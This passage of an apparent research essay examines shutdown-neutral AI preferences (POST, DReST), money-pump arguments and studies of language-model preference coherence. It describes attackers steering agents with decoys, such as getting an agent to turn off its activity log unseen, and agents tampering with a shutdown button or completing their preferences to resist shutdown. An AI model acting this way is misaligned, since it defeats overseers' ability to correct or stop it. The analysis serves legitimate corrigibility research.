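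Hashidate and Yoshihara propose that in decisions about giving, violations occur only when the new option is more generous than anything already available. In their example, a charity adds a conspicuously large suggested donation to its web page. Hardly anyone selects it, but their model predicts that adding it makes people more likely to choose the middle amount and less likely to choose the smallest. In an illustration with $10, someone who can either keep everything or split it evenly chooses the even split with probability 0.285. If they can also give everything away, this probability rises to 0.322.

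### When a better long life makes the short one likelier

An agent that satisfies POST can break regularity without decoys or a preference for randomising. Suppose it can choose a short life or one of two long lives, and has no preference between the long ones. Under POST, it also has no preference between the short life and either long one. Under Maximality, it picks at random among the options that it doesn't rank below any other available option. If it gives each life an equal chance, it picks each with probability 1/3.

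If a third long life becomes available and the agent prefers it to the other two, the agent stops choosing those two and picks the short life or the new one with equal probability. The probability of choosing the short life therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 because a better long life was added, which violates regularity.

This doesn't happen if the agent first picks a length, with equal probabilities, and then chooses the best life of that length:

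| Menu | Chance of the short life, choosing evenly among unbeaten lives | Chance of the short life, choosing a length first |
|---|---|---|
| One short life and two equally good long ones | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The same, plus a better long life | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One short life and 99 equally good long ones | 1/100 | 1/2 |

Choosing a length first is equivalent to drawing a complete ranking at random, where each ranking puts the lengths in some order and the best life of each length ahead of the others of that length. Choosing by a randomly drawn ranking of this kind can't break regularity. However, the agent needs a complete ranking of the lives within each length, possibly with ties. If some long lives were unranked against each other and the agent chose with equal probability among the unbeaten ones, adding a long life that beat two or more of them would make the rest more likely to be chosen, which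 breaks regularity.

DReST, the reward function used to train POST, favours choosing a length first. Thornley and colleagues proved that the policy that earns the most reward picks every length with equal probability, so it would choose the short life half the time on every menu in the table. An agent that chose evenly among the three lives in the first row would score about 0.92 on NEUTRALITY instead of 1. The experiments with language models don't show which rule the models learned, because each prompt had only one best life of each length, so both rules give the same probabilities. A test with two equally good long lives would distinguish the rules.

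The difference matters mainly when an agent can choose its length directly. A deployed agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ranks nearly every pair of options it meets, so it would rarely choose at random in this way.

### Who gets to add the options

If an agent satisfies regularity, adding options to its menu can make it less likely to choose an existing option, but never more likely. An agent that breaks regularity doesn't have this protection, so anyone who can add options may be able to steer it towards a particular choice.

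Overseers who wanted the agent in the first row of the table to choose the short life more often could offer it a better long life, without retraining it or changing the short life. But an attacker could then add eight more long lives that the agent considered just as good as the new one, and the chance of the short life would fall from 1/2 to 1/10. The overseers could restore it to 1/2 by adding a long life better than all nine, so the advantage goes to whoever adds options last.

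Decoys would give an attacker a less visible method. Suppose an agent that buys software for a company is as susceptible to decoys as people are. A seller could make the agent more likely to buy its ordinary product by listing an overpriced version next to it. Someone who wanted the agent to switch off its activity log could add the option of switching off the log and losing a day's work. The decoy would work even if the agent didn't choose it, so a record of the agent's actions might show nothing unusual. Investigators would also need a record of the options it had considered.

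Developers control an agent's menu of options during testing. Once the agent is browsing the web and reading other people's files, strangers supply many of its options. Those strangers could therefore exploit any violation of regularity that an overseer relied on.

An agent that chooses a length first is harder to manipulate, but not immune. If a menu has one short life and one long one, adding lives of nine other lengths would lower the chance of the short life from 1/2 to 1/11. Regularity permits this because it only rules out increases in the probability of existing options. Still, adding options could not make a dangerous option that was already on the menu more likely.

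Overseers can make shutdown more likely without an agent that violates regularity. They can remove other options, and regularity allows those that remain to become more likely. This method is also harder for outsiders to copy, because someone who can add text to a web page usually can't remove the agent's other choices.

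## Would a capable agent close the gaps in its own preferences?

Strangers can exploit a trained-in violation by adding options, and the agent might also remove the violation itself. POST keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only while the agent lacks a preference between long lives and short ones. Some researchers expect a capable agent to notice that such gaps put it at a disadvantage and commit to choosing as if they weren't there. If it filled them by ranking long lives above short ones, it would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

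### Two free swaps

The cost of a gap appears when choices come one after another. The ice cream customer has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint, but prefers mint choc chip to plain mint. Call plain mint A, mint choc chip A+ and pistachio B. The customer is holding A and knows that two free swaps are coming:

```
Holding A
├── keep A ..................... ends with A
└── swap A for B
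    ├── keep B ................. ends with B
    └── swap B for A+ .......... ends with A+
```

The customer has no preference between swapping for B and keeping A, or between B and A+. If they choose at random each time, they end up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and A+ a quarter of the time. Ending up with A is a mistake by their own standards, because they could have had A+ for nothing. Decision theorists call this a single-sweetening money pump. They call a strategy dominated if another available strategy leads to something the agent prefers. In the reverse case, the customer starts with A+, swaps it for B, then swaps B for A, and has lost the chocolate chips.

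These preferences don't force the customer to lose. Gustafsson calls such pumps non-forcing and doubts that they would work for exploiting people, since the customer may stop at B, and the exploiter has then only traded one flavour for another. But an agent that cares about its results still has a reason to avoid such pumps. An agent that satisfies POST is in the customer's position if A is a short life with one paperclip, A+ is a short life with two, and B is a long life.

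### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that this disadvantage would lead an agent to close its gaps. Wentworth had earlier written that there was nothing inherently wrong with incomplete preferences. Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, argued otherwise. Thornley's proposal, then a contest entry, gave Wentworth a reason to develop the argument.

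Their example has two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

The friends hold one pizza and get offers to swap it for another, chosen at random. They accept only if both of them like the new one better. Together they act like a single agent with the ice cream customer's preferences. The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom, because both friends do, but it has no preference between anchovy and either of these, because one friend always vetoes the swap.

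The vetoes stop the pair from moving from mushroom to anchovy, or from anchovy to pepperoni, although both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto the first move, and in exchange David promises not to veto the second. The pair now has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether David gains from this depends on which offers are common. Suppose the friends start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and get a single offer. The offer is pepperoni with probability 0.6, and anchovy or cheese with probability 0.2 each.

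| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Both give them up | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| John gives his up, David has a 1/3 chance of giving his up | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.4 | 1.9 |

If both give up their vetoes, David is worse off because the pair trades anchovy away more often than it gets it. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the friends draw lots when they sign the contract. With the right odds, the pair ends up with anchovy just as often as before. The only change is that it ends up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both friends prefer.

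Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if they contain three options, A, B and C, such that the agent prefers A to B but has no preference between C and either of them. They argue that an agent with such preferences can always gain by filling the gaps at random. Sometimes accepting C in place of B makes C more common, and sometimes giving up C for A makes it rarer, so the agent can balance the two to get A more often and B less often while C stays equally common. They also show that preferences without such a trio fit a utility function, because the options fall into groups that form a single ranking. An agent with strongly incomplete preferences therefore has an incentive to keep changing them until it becomes a utility maximiser. The agent needn't consist of two people, since a single agent could make the same commitment or rewrite itself.

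They present the argument as a sketch and identify several weak points:

- The friends trade short-sightedly, never accepting a worse pizza now in the hope of a better one later, yet they sign a contract purely for the sake of later trades. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent in advance.
- If vegetarians nearby were offering sausage pizza for mushroom, the friends might want mushroom in order to trade it. The argument would then have to use each pizza's value for trading, which changes as time runs out and as the friends learn more. The contract would have to be a policy instead of a fixed ranking.
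- The friends have the same beliefs about which offers are coming. If they disagreed, there might be no odds that both found attractive, though they could perhaps make up for this with bets or insurance.

The friends also keep what they have when they lack a preference, whereas Thornley's agents choose at random. But the trick also works on agents that choose at random. The ice cream customer could commit to always taking the first swap and to taking the second with probability 3/4. They would then end up with B a quarter of the time, as before, and with A+ the rest of the time. The argument requires an agent that would otherwise sometimes end up with A.

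### Is there a theorem?

The pizza argument draws on an older, more general claim. For about fifteen years, people in AI safety have cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and concluded that none proves this.

Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, or in similar ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss. But these arguments, like Cox's theorem, are about degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem does connect undominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

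A critic responded by proving that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can pump money out of it, it must avoid a certain kind of cycle. But, as the critic acknowledged, an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences. The two sides agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake. The argument for expected utility maximisation therefore needs a separate reason to expect completeness. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also depend on completeness.

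### A rule that only breaks ties

Thornley also proposes a rule that protects agents with gaps by forbidding them to choose anything they like less than an option they turned down earlier. A customer who has swapped mint choc chip for pistachio will therefore not swap the pistachio for plain mint. A customer who starts with plain mint, as in the diagram, needs to look ahead. They see that they could get A+, so instead of keeping A, they take the first swap and then choose either B or A+.

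The rule never requires an agent to choose against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbade the agent's favourite remaining option because the agent had turned down something better. By transitivity, that earlier option would also be better than any remaining option the agent liked less than its favourite, so the rule would forbid those too. If that left no permitted option, the agent would have foreseen the problem and taken the earlier option. The rule therefore only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

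Wentworth objects that agents often don't know which offers are coming. When someone offers anchovy for mushroom, the friends can't tell whether they can later swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Thornley replies that an agent can treat its uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will offer A+ for B, and the agent would accept that offer with probability p. Swapping A for B is then a lottery that yields A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. If the agent prefers this lottery to A, it swaps, and if it has no preference, either choice is acceptable.

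Thornley thinks it is too strict to call keeping A a mistake just because the agent either prefers every outcome of the lottery to A or can't rank it against A. Suppose A is a career as an accountant, A+ is the same career with an extra dollar of salary, and B is a career as a musician. If you can't rank the two careers, you don't have to give up accountancy for a lottery that will almost certainly make you a musician and will otherwise make you an accountant with an extra dollar.

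The strict standard also produces cycles. Let B+ and B− be slightly better and slightly worse than B, let A− be slightly worse than A, and suppose that a coin toss decides what each option yields:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B− | A+ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A− | B+ |

Option 1 is better than option 2 on heads, and the agent can't rank them on tails. By the strict standard, it should prefer 1 to 2 and, in the same way, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. These preferences are cyclic, so an agent that met the standard to avoid a money pump that doesn't force a loss would become vulnerable to pumps that do.

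### What Petersen proved

Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that gaps needn't lead to losses. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, so the customer who chooses at random is not invulnerable.

Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), the agent first discards any plan still open to it that is worse than another, along with any that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It then picks any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another remaining plan at an earlier step. As with Thornley's rule, this second part only breaks ties. Petersen doesn't assume full transitivity, only that the preferences contain no cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next.

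The results cover three ways of planning. A naive agent makes a new plan at every step without asking whether it will stick to it. If it knows what choices are coming and follows DSM, it never ends up with something worse than another plan would have given it. This remains true when chance plays a part, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and reasons backwards from them, and Petersen's result for this agent doesn't need that condition. A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out, so it is protected by construction.

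Avoiding dominated strategies therefore doesn't require an agent to maximise utility. When a reader asked where the pizza argument fails, Petersen answered that the friends look only one step ahead and keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative. An agent that plans ahead and doesn't favour what it already has can avoid the loss without a contract.

However, the proofs don't directly cover the agent Thornley wants. To deal with chance, Petersen represents an agent by a set of expected-utility rankings, and the agent prefers one lottery to another only when all the rankings agree. Such preferences satisfy independence, which a neutral agent's preferences violate. Petersen said in the comments that combining DSM with Thornley's other conditions still needed formal study.

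### Complete in all but name

A rule could protect an agent from losses and still make it act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern and, in a section written with Eric Chen, argues that it doesn't arise when the agent knows what choices it may face. A mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water might pick one at random and start walking. We can then predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for the one it picked, since it could just as well have picked the other.

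Unexpected offers are harder to deal with. Suppose the ice cream customer takes pistachio over mint choc chip, expecting no further choices. Then someone offers to swap the pistachio for plain mint. The customer has no preference between pistachio and plain mint, but the rule forbids plain mint because they turned down mint choc chip earlier. They will refuse the swap every time, just as they would if they preferred pistachio.

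Petersen proves that this effect is limited, at least where chance plays no part. If the surprise adds no new outcomes, the effect never occurs. If it does add some, all the outcomes can be sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none in different classes. However many choices the agent has made, each class still contains at least one outcome that the rule never requires it to give up for an outcome in another class. For an agent that satisfies POST and can rank all lives of equal length, each length is a class. The best life of each length therefore remains acceptable, and the safety argument requires a gap between these lives.

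In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that this definition of trammelling misses the point. On Wentworth's reading, an agent following DSM picks a plan at the first step and then acts like an agent whose complete preferences favour that plan, so its preferences are in effect completed at the start. If nobody presses the shutdown button in that plan, the agent may stop people from pressing it, even though another plan would have been equally acceptable.

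Petersen replied that the gaps would still show up in other choices. From a menu of A, A+ and B, the agent takes A+ or B. If it were indifferent between the two, we would expect it to reliably take B+ from a menu of A+, B and B+, but it doesn't. Thornley adds that an agent following the tie-breaking rule might swap A for B, swap B back for A, and then refuse to swap A for B+. No agent with complete preferences would do this. These replies show that the agent keeps its gaps, but Wentworth is right that an observer who sees it carry out a single plan may find no sign of them.

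For shutdown, how an agent fills its preference gaps matters more than whether it fills them. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ already has complete preferences over nearly every choice it faces in deployment, and it allows shutdown because those preferences ignore the odds of each length of life. Filling the remaining gaps would make it dangerous only if it then gave weight to those odds. The simple money pumps would also rarely work on such an agent, because they require a choice between a certain short life and a certain long one, and outside training almost every option leaves every length possible.

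### A deal between short lives and long ones

Wentworth has another worry that applies even to an agent that ignores these odds. An agent could satisfy POST as a committee of two members, one that cares only about short lives and one that cares only about long ones. The two members could agree to seek shutdown when a short life would go well and to prevent it when a long life would go well.

Suppose that half of an agent's days are slow and half are busy, and that the chance of an early shutdown is 50% on either kind of day:

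| Kind of day | Value of a short life | Value of a long life |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 5 |
| Busy | 1 | 9 |

If the agent leaves the button alone, its short lives are worth 2.5 on average and its long lives 7. If it nearly always causes shutdown on slow days and prevents it on busy days, its short lives are worth about 4 and its long lives about 9. The overall chance of shutdown is still 50%, but the agent does better in both short and long lives. A neutral agent that plans before it knows what kind of day it will have will therefore be willing to give up almost 1.5 units a day to tamper with the button. This is another case of managing the news, like Thornley's example of an agent that builds a robot before a coin toss.

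Once the agent learns that the day is slow, causing shutdown makes it worse off at either length, so it prefers to leave the button alone. It will drop its plan to tamper if it uses earlier plans only to break ties, but it will go ahead if it carries out its plans even against its current preferences. Designers who want to protect the gaps with resolute choice therefore have to instil the weaker, tie-breaking kind. They also need to stop the agent from binding itself in advance, for instance by building a machine to carry out the plan.

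### Is it rational to stick to the plan?

Gustafsson argues that even the weaker kind is not something rationality requires, and has a pump against gaps that forces a loss without it. In an ice cream version, the customer is holding plain mint and faces up to four choices:

1. Pay 10 cents to keep the mint and leave, or go on.
2. Pay 20 cents to keep the mint and leave, or go on.
3. Swap the mint for pistachio for free and leave, or go on.
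4. Keep the mint for free, or pay 10 cents to swap it for pistachio.

Assume these small payments don't create a preference between the flavours. At step 4, the customer might choose either option. At step 3, continuing could therefore end with paying for pistachio, which is worse than getting it free, and couldn't end with anything they prefer to free pistachio, so a cautious customer takes the free pistachio. At step 2, the choice is then between mint for 20 cents and free pistachio, and they might choose either. At step 1, continuing could therefore end with paying 20 cents for the mint, and couldn't end with anything they prefer to paying 10, so the cautious customer pays 10 cents for an ice cream they already had.

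Thornley's rule prevents this. At step 4, the customer won't pay for pistachio after turning it down for free, so they keep the mint. At step 2, they won't pay 20 cents after refusing to pay 10. Continuing at step 1 can therefore lead only to free pistachio or free mint, so they have no reason to pay.

Gustafsson calls this kind of resoluteness the Conservative Approach, which says that you follow a plan you have adopted unless you prefer not to. He accepts that it would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. By step 4, the free pistachio is no longer available, and having turned it down is a sunk cost. The customer has no preference between the remaining options, so it is hard to see why choosing either would be irrational.

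Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, a developer needs only an agent that can follow the rule and does. His argument shows that the agent may have no reason to follow the rule at step 4, but not that it has a reason to break the rule. The agent doesn't give up anything it prefers at that moment, and following the rule throughout saves it money. This makes completeness a better axiom to break than transitivity. To avoid being pumped, an agent with cyclic preferences must at some step choose an option it likes less than another available one, or change its preferences, which would mean admitting that those preferences were the problem.

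The rule requires the agent to remember what it turned down. An AI system that starts each session with no record of the last one could trade A+ for B on Monday and B for A on Tuesday. Filling the gaps in its preferences would prevent this, but so would keeping a record.

### What a capable agent would turn itself into

An agent that can keep its preference gaps without losing anything may still close them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which developed the idea of corrigibility, expects greater capability to make corrigibility harder to maintain. In arguments reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), MIRI argues that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that developers' safeguards are obstacles too. Special exceptions for when people want to correct the agent would therefore be fragile.

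The post's commenters disagreed about whether this pressure extends to completeness. One suggested considering very capable agents that survive their developers' selection, which doesn't require immunity to every money pump. Another replied that being very capable will itself push an agent to modify itself to avoid such pumps, whatever its developers intend. The first commenter answered that it seems possible to build an agent that won't give itself complete preferences. An assistant with complete preferences might try to settle the Israeli–Palestinian conflict when asked to build a website. Others pointed out that people, companies and animals are capable without fitting von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms well. Defenders of the axioms called them the best available theory of rational agents, but that is a weak reason to expect a future system to rewrite itself to fit them.

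Petersen's proofs refute the strongest form of the worry, that any agent with gaps must either suffer losses or complete its preferences. In his later objections, Wentworth accepts that DSM avoids losses but questions how the agent will behave around a shutdown button. He also suggests that a single agent with gaps would make the same commitments as a committee that trades internally, but says he has never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for an example in which such an agent strictly prefers a commitment to what it would have done under DSM, and the commenters didn't produce one that settled the matter. The debate about POST has partly moved on to other problems. Thorstad, for instance, objected in 2026 to the performance that POST gives up, not to its stability.

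No experiment has yet directly tested whether a capable agent would close these gaps. The language models that Cullen and colleagues trained with DReST answered one prompt at a time, so they never had to remember an option they had turned down or plan for a later offer. Researchers could give the same models a short life, then offer to swap it for a long one, and then offer to swap that for a better short life. They could also let the models commit to a ranking before the first offer, and check whether those that committed became more willing to give something up for a later shutdown.

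## Do larger models choose more consistently?

No one has tested how long trained gaps would last, but researchers have measured how consistently ordinary models choose. If larger models obey the axioms more closely, a trained-in violation has to persist despite that trend.

The best-known evidence for the trend comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They collected 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability of each choice. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

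### Decisive answers and complete preferences

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models gave more lopsided answers and stuck to them more often when the framing changed. This is weak evidence for their view that models' preferences become more complete as capability grows, because a model can look indecisive without having a preferential gap. An indifferent agent has complete preferences but picks at random. A model that always chooses the first option also looks indecisive, because its answers split evenly when the experimenter swaps the order. The researchers didn't test for a preferential gap by improving one of the options.

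Other studies define completeness differently. Tak and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, and counted a violation if the answer changed or the model called the options incomparable. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) count a model as complete if it answers with one of the offered labels. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.758 because it put about a quarter of its probability on other words. None of the three completeness studies tests for the kind of gap that POST requires.

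Even a clear answer can be hard to interpret. Tak and colleagues quote the reasoning of a Qwen3 model choosing between $20 and $30. The model writes that it can't receive money and so should answer "Indifferent", but then it answers "B".

### How often do preferences run in a circle?

Transitivity is easier to test, by having a model choose between each pair of three options and checking whether its choices form a cycle. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rate of cycles fell sharply with capability, to below 1% in the largest models.

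They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Because the choices are partly random, the function gives each option a bell curve of possible values and predicts that the model will choose whichever option draws the higher value. These predictions were more accurate for larger models, but a good fit doesn't rule out gaps. Suppose that plain mint has an average value of 0 and mint choc chip an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, while pistachio has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The function then predicts that mint choc chip is chosen over plain mint 99% of the time, and that pistachio splits almost evenly with both. It fits the gap by treating it as uncertainty about pistachio's value. It couldn't fit the choices of an agent that satisfies POST in the same way, because such an agent also chooses reliably between long lives. The long lives'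 averages would have to be far apart compared with their spreads, so a short life couldn't split evenly with all of them.

Models give up nothing when they answer questions about parrots, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They chose between two questions to answer in 900 pairings and between two professional tasks to do in another 720. On the questions, more capable models made fewer cyclic choices, with a correlation of −0.67.

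Position bias explains part of this trend. Some models strongly favour the first or the second option listed. Since the experimenters randomised the order, such a model's choices form cycles much as random choices would. When Wang and colleagues removed the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include all the models, because choosing by position is inconsistent whatever its cause. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's choices, but a model can lose its position bias without its preferences becoming more consistent.

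Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investments with different expected returns and risks. They asked every question with the options in both orders to correct for the effect of position, and the models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. The transitivity score is the share of cases in which a model that preferred a to b and b to c also preferred a to c. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

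A model doesn't have to be large to be consistent about simple economic choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly divided a budget between two goods. It averaged above 0.997 on an index that reaches 1 when the choices fit a utility function, and did better than people did in comparable experiments.

Models' moral choices are less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two vignettes described the worse moral violation. Each vignette described a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Each model judged twelve sets of 21 pairs, covering six severity levels in two presentation orders.

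In 60% of the sets, a single ranking matched the model's majority choice on every pair. Choosing by coin toss would produce this result in about one set in 400, so the models' choices have structure. But only 13% of the sets fitted a ranking when Wasson and colleagues required the model to follow it at least 90% of the time, and only 22% were consistent with random switching between several rankings. A model that satisfied POST by choosing a length first and then the best life of that length would pass the random-switching test. Most of the inconsistency in ordinary models is therefore less orderly than the kind a designer would want. Reversing the order of the vignettes changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

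When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, however, four of the five models had a neat ranking, and these rankings matched none of the individual sets. A small example shows how this can happen:

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The first set contains a cycle, and the second contains the same cycle in reverse, but averaging them puts A above B and B above C. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over framings and orders, which may have produced some of the consistency they found.

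### Making an option slightly better

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is easy. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most attractive. The versions might range from a treaty that protects a few species to one that protects nearly all of them. They then had models choose between each version and the same 30 outside statements, repeating each comparison 20 times. Against the same outside statement, a consistent model should never choose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one.

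On average across 16 model configurations, the models passed in 59.5% of the pairings of a ladder with a statement. When choosing between two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they weren't confused about the ladders. A model could therefore prefer rung five to rung four, but choose rung five less often than rung four when the alternative was a third statement.

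| Share of ladder–statement pairings passed | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Model size predicted consistency poorly in these results. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning. Reasoning mattered more than size within the GPT-5.4 family, though it made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

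The test is strict, since a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Most choices still moved in the right direction, and on average, a curve that never reverses direction accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates. But a model can also pass by rejecting all seven rungs, because its win rate then never falls. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rates barely changed from rung to rung. Some of its consistency may come from preferences so strong that no version of the statement could overturn them.

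These ladders resemble the ice cream test with more flavours, so they could in principle reveal preferential gaps. But Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. A model that favoured an option only 51–49 would look completely decided. At a higher temperature, a gap would appear as a series of roughly even splits, but the win rates would vary by chance, and the strict test would count that variation as inconsistency.

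*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compared six models' numerical answers to different types of questions about the same offers. None of the models gave answers that all fitted a single utility function, and changing the type of question sometimes reversed which offer a model seemed to prefer.

### Adding an option to the menu

The models in Buchanan and Foster's study did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers added a third investment that was clearly worse than the original two and measured how much this changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and 0.5 means they tripled or fell to a third. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

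Comparing smaller and larger models from the same developer gives an uneven picture:

| Smaller → larger model | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B → 14B | 0.957 → 0.983 | 0.644 → 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.920 → 0.763 |
| Gemma 2 9B → Gemma 4 31B | 0.986 → 0.968 | 0.327 → 0.122 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.586 → 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku → 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857 → 1.000 | 0.498 → 0.503 |

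In four of the five comparisons, the larger model was more sensitive to the useless third option. This may partly reflect how the score works. A model with stronger preferences has more extreme odds, so the same proportional change in how much it values two options shifts those odds further.

A change in the odds doesn't necessarily break menu-independence, because the model may still rank the two options in the same order. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ranking stays fairly stable while its strength varies, and that this variation affects the choice only when the model is close to indifferent. But a model trained to choose evenly between long and short lives is always close to indifferent between them, so irrelevant details of the menu could push it towards one length, even if they made no visible difference to a model with firm preferences.

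*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested one commercial model, Jev, on sorting short texts such as bank customers' queries into categories. Every kind of added category changed the odds between the original ones. Adding a near-copy of an existing category changed the model's top choice in 15% of cases, and other additions changed it in 5% to 6%. A decoy resembling the wrong answer took probability away from that answer and raised the odds of the right one by about 10%, the opposite of the decoy effect in people. Regularity allows an added option to take probability from a similar one, so these results are not evidence that the model breaks that axiom.

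### Choosing between gambles

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility a model assigned to a lottery with the expected utility of its outcomes. The difference shrank as models became more capable, even when the model had to estimate the odds itself, as with the result of the 2028 US presidential election. This suggests that larger models come closer to maximising expected utility, but the comparison doesn't test independence and continuity separately.

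Tak and colleagues tested continuity and independence separately. For continuity, a model chose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch from the sure $20 to the gamble only once. For independence, the researchers added the same 33% chance of $10 to two options and checked whether the model's choice changed. In both tests, they told the model to maximise its monetary gain. Reasoning models' better scores therefore show that they are better at applying a given rule, but show little about what they would prefer without it.

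Even a clear failure may not show which axiom a model has broken. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives the example of Allais's raffles, where people's choices are usually explained as violations of independence. But Isaac Levi explained the same choices by assuming that people can't compare every pair of options, in which case they needn't violate independence.

### Inconsistent mistakes

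In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and divide its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes average out to the right answer.

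They tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Task difficulty explains only part of this. When they split the attempts at each question by length, the longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

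As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The larger models weren't necessarily more erratic overall, because error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, which can rise even when variance falls. For example, if bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 2, total error falls from 12 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 67%.

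These findings seem to conflict with those of Ajayi and Tak, whose models usually became more consistent when they could reason. But Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose when a model happened to reason for longer than usual, while giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced it in most cases. Averaging several answers also reduced it, though an agent can't average actions that it can't undo.

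Incoherent errors are also a different thing from incoherent preferences. Imagine three agents comparing A, B and C in pairs, where the correct answer is always the letter that comes first in the alphabet. The last column uses squared error, one of the versions that Hägele and colleagues tried:

| Agent | Do its choices fit one ranking? | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the later letter | Yes | 0 |
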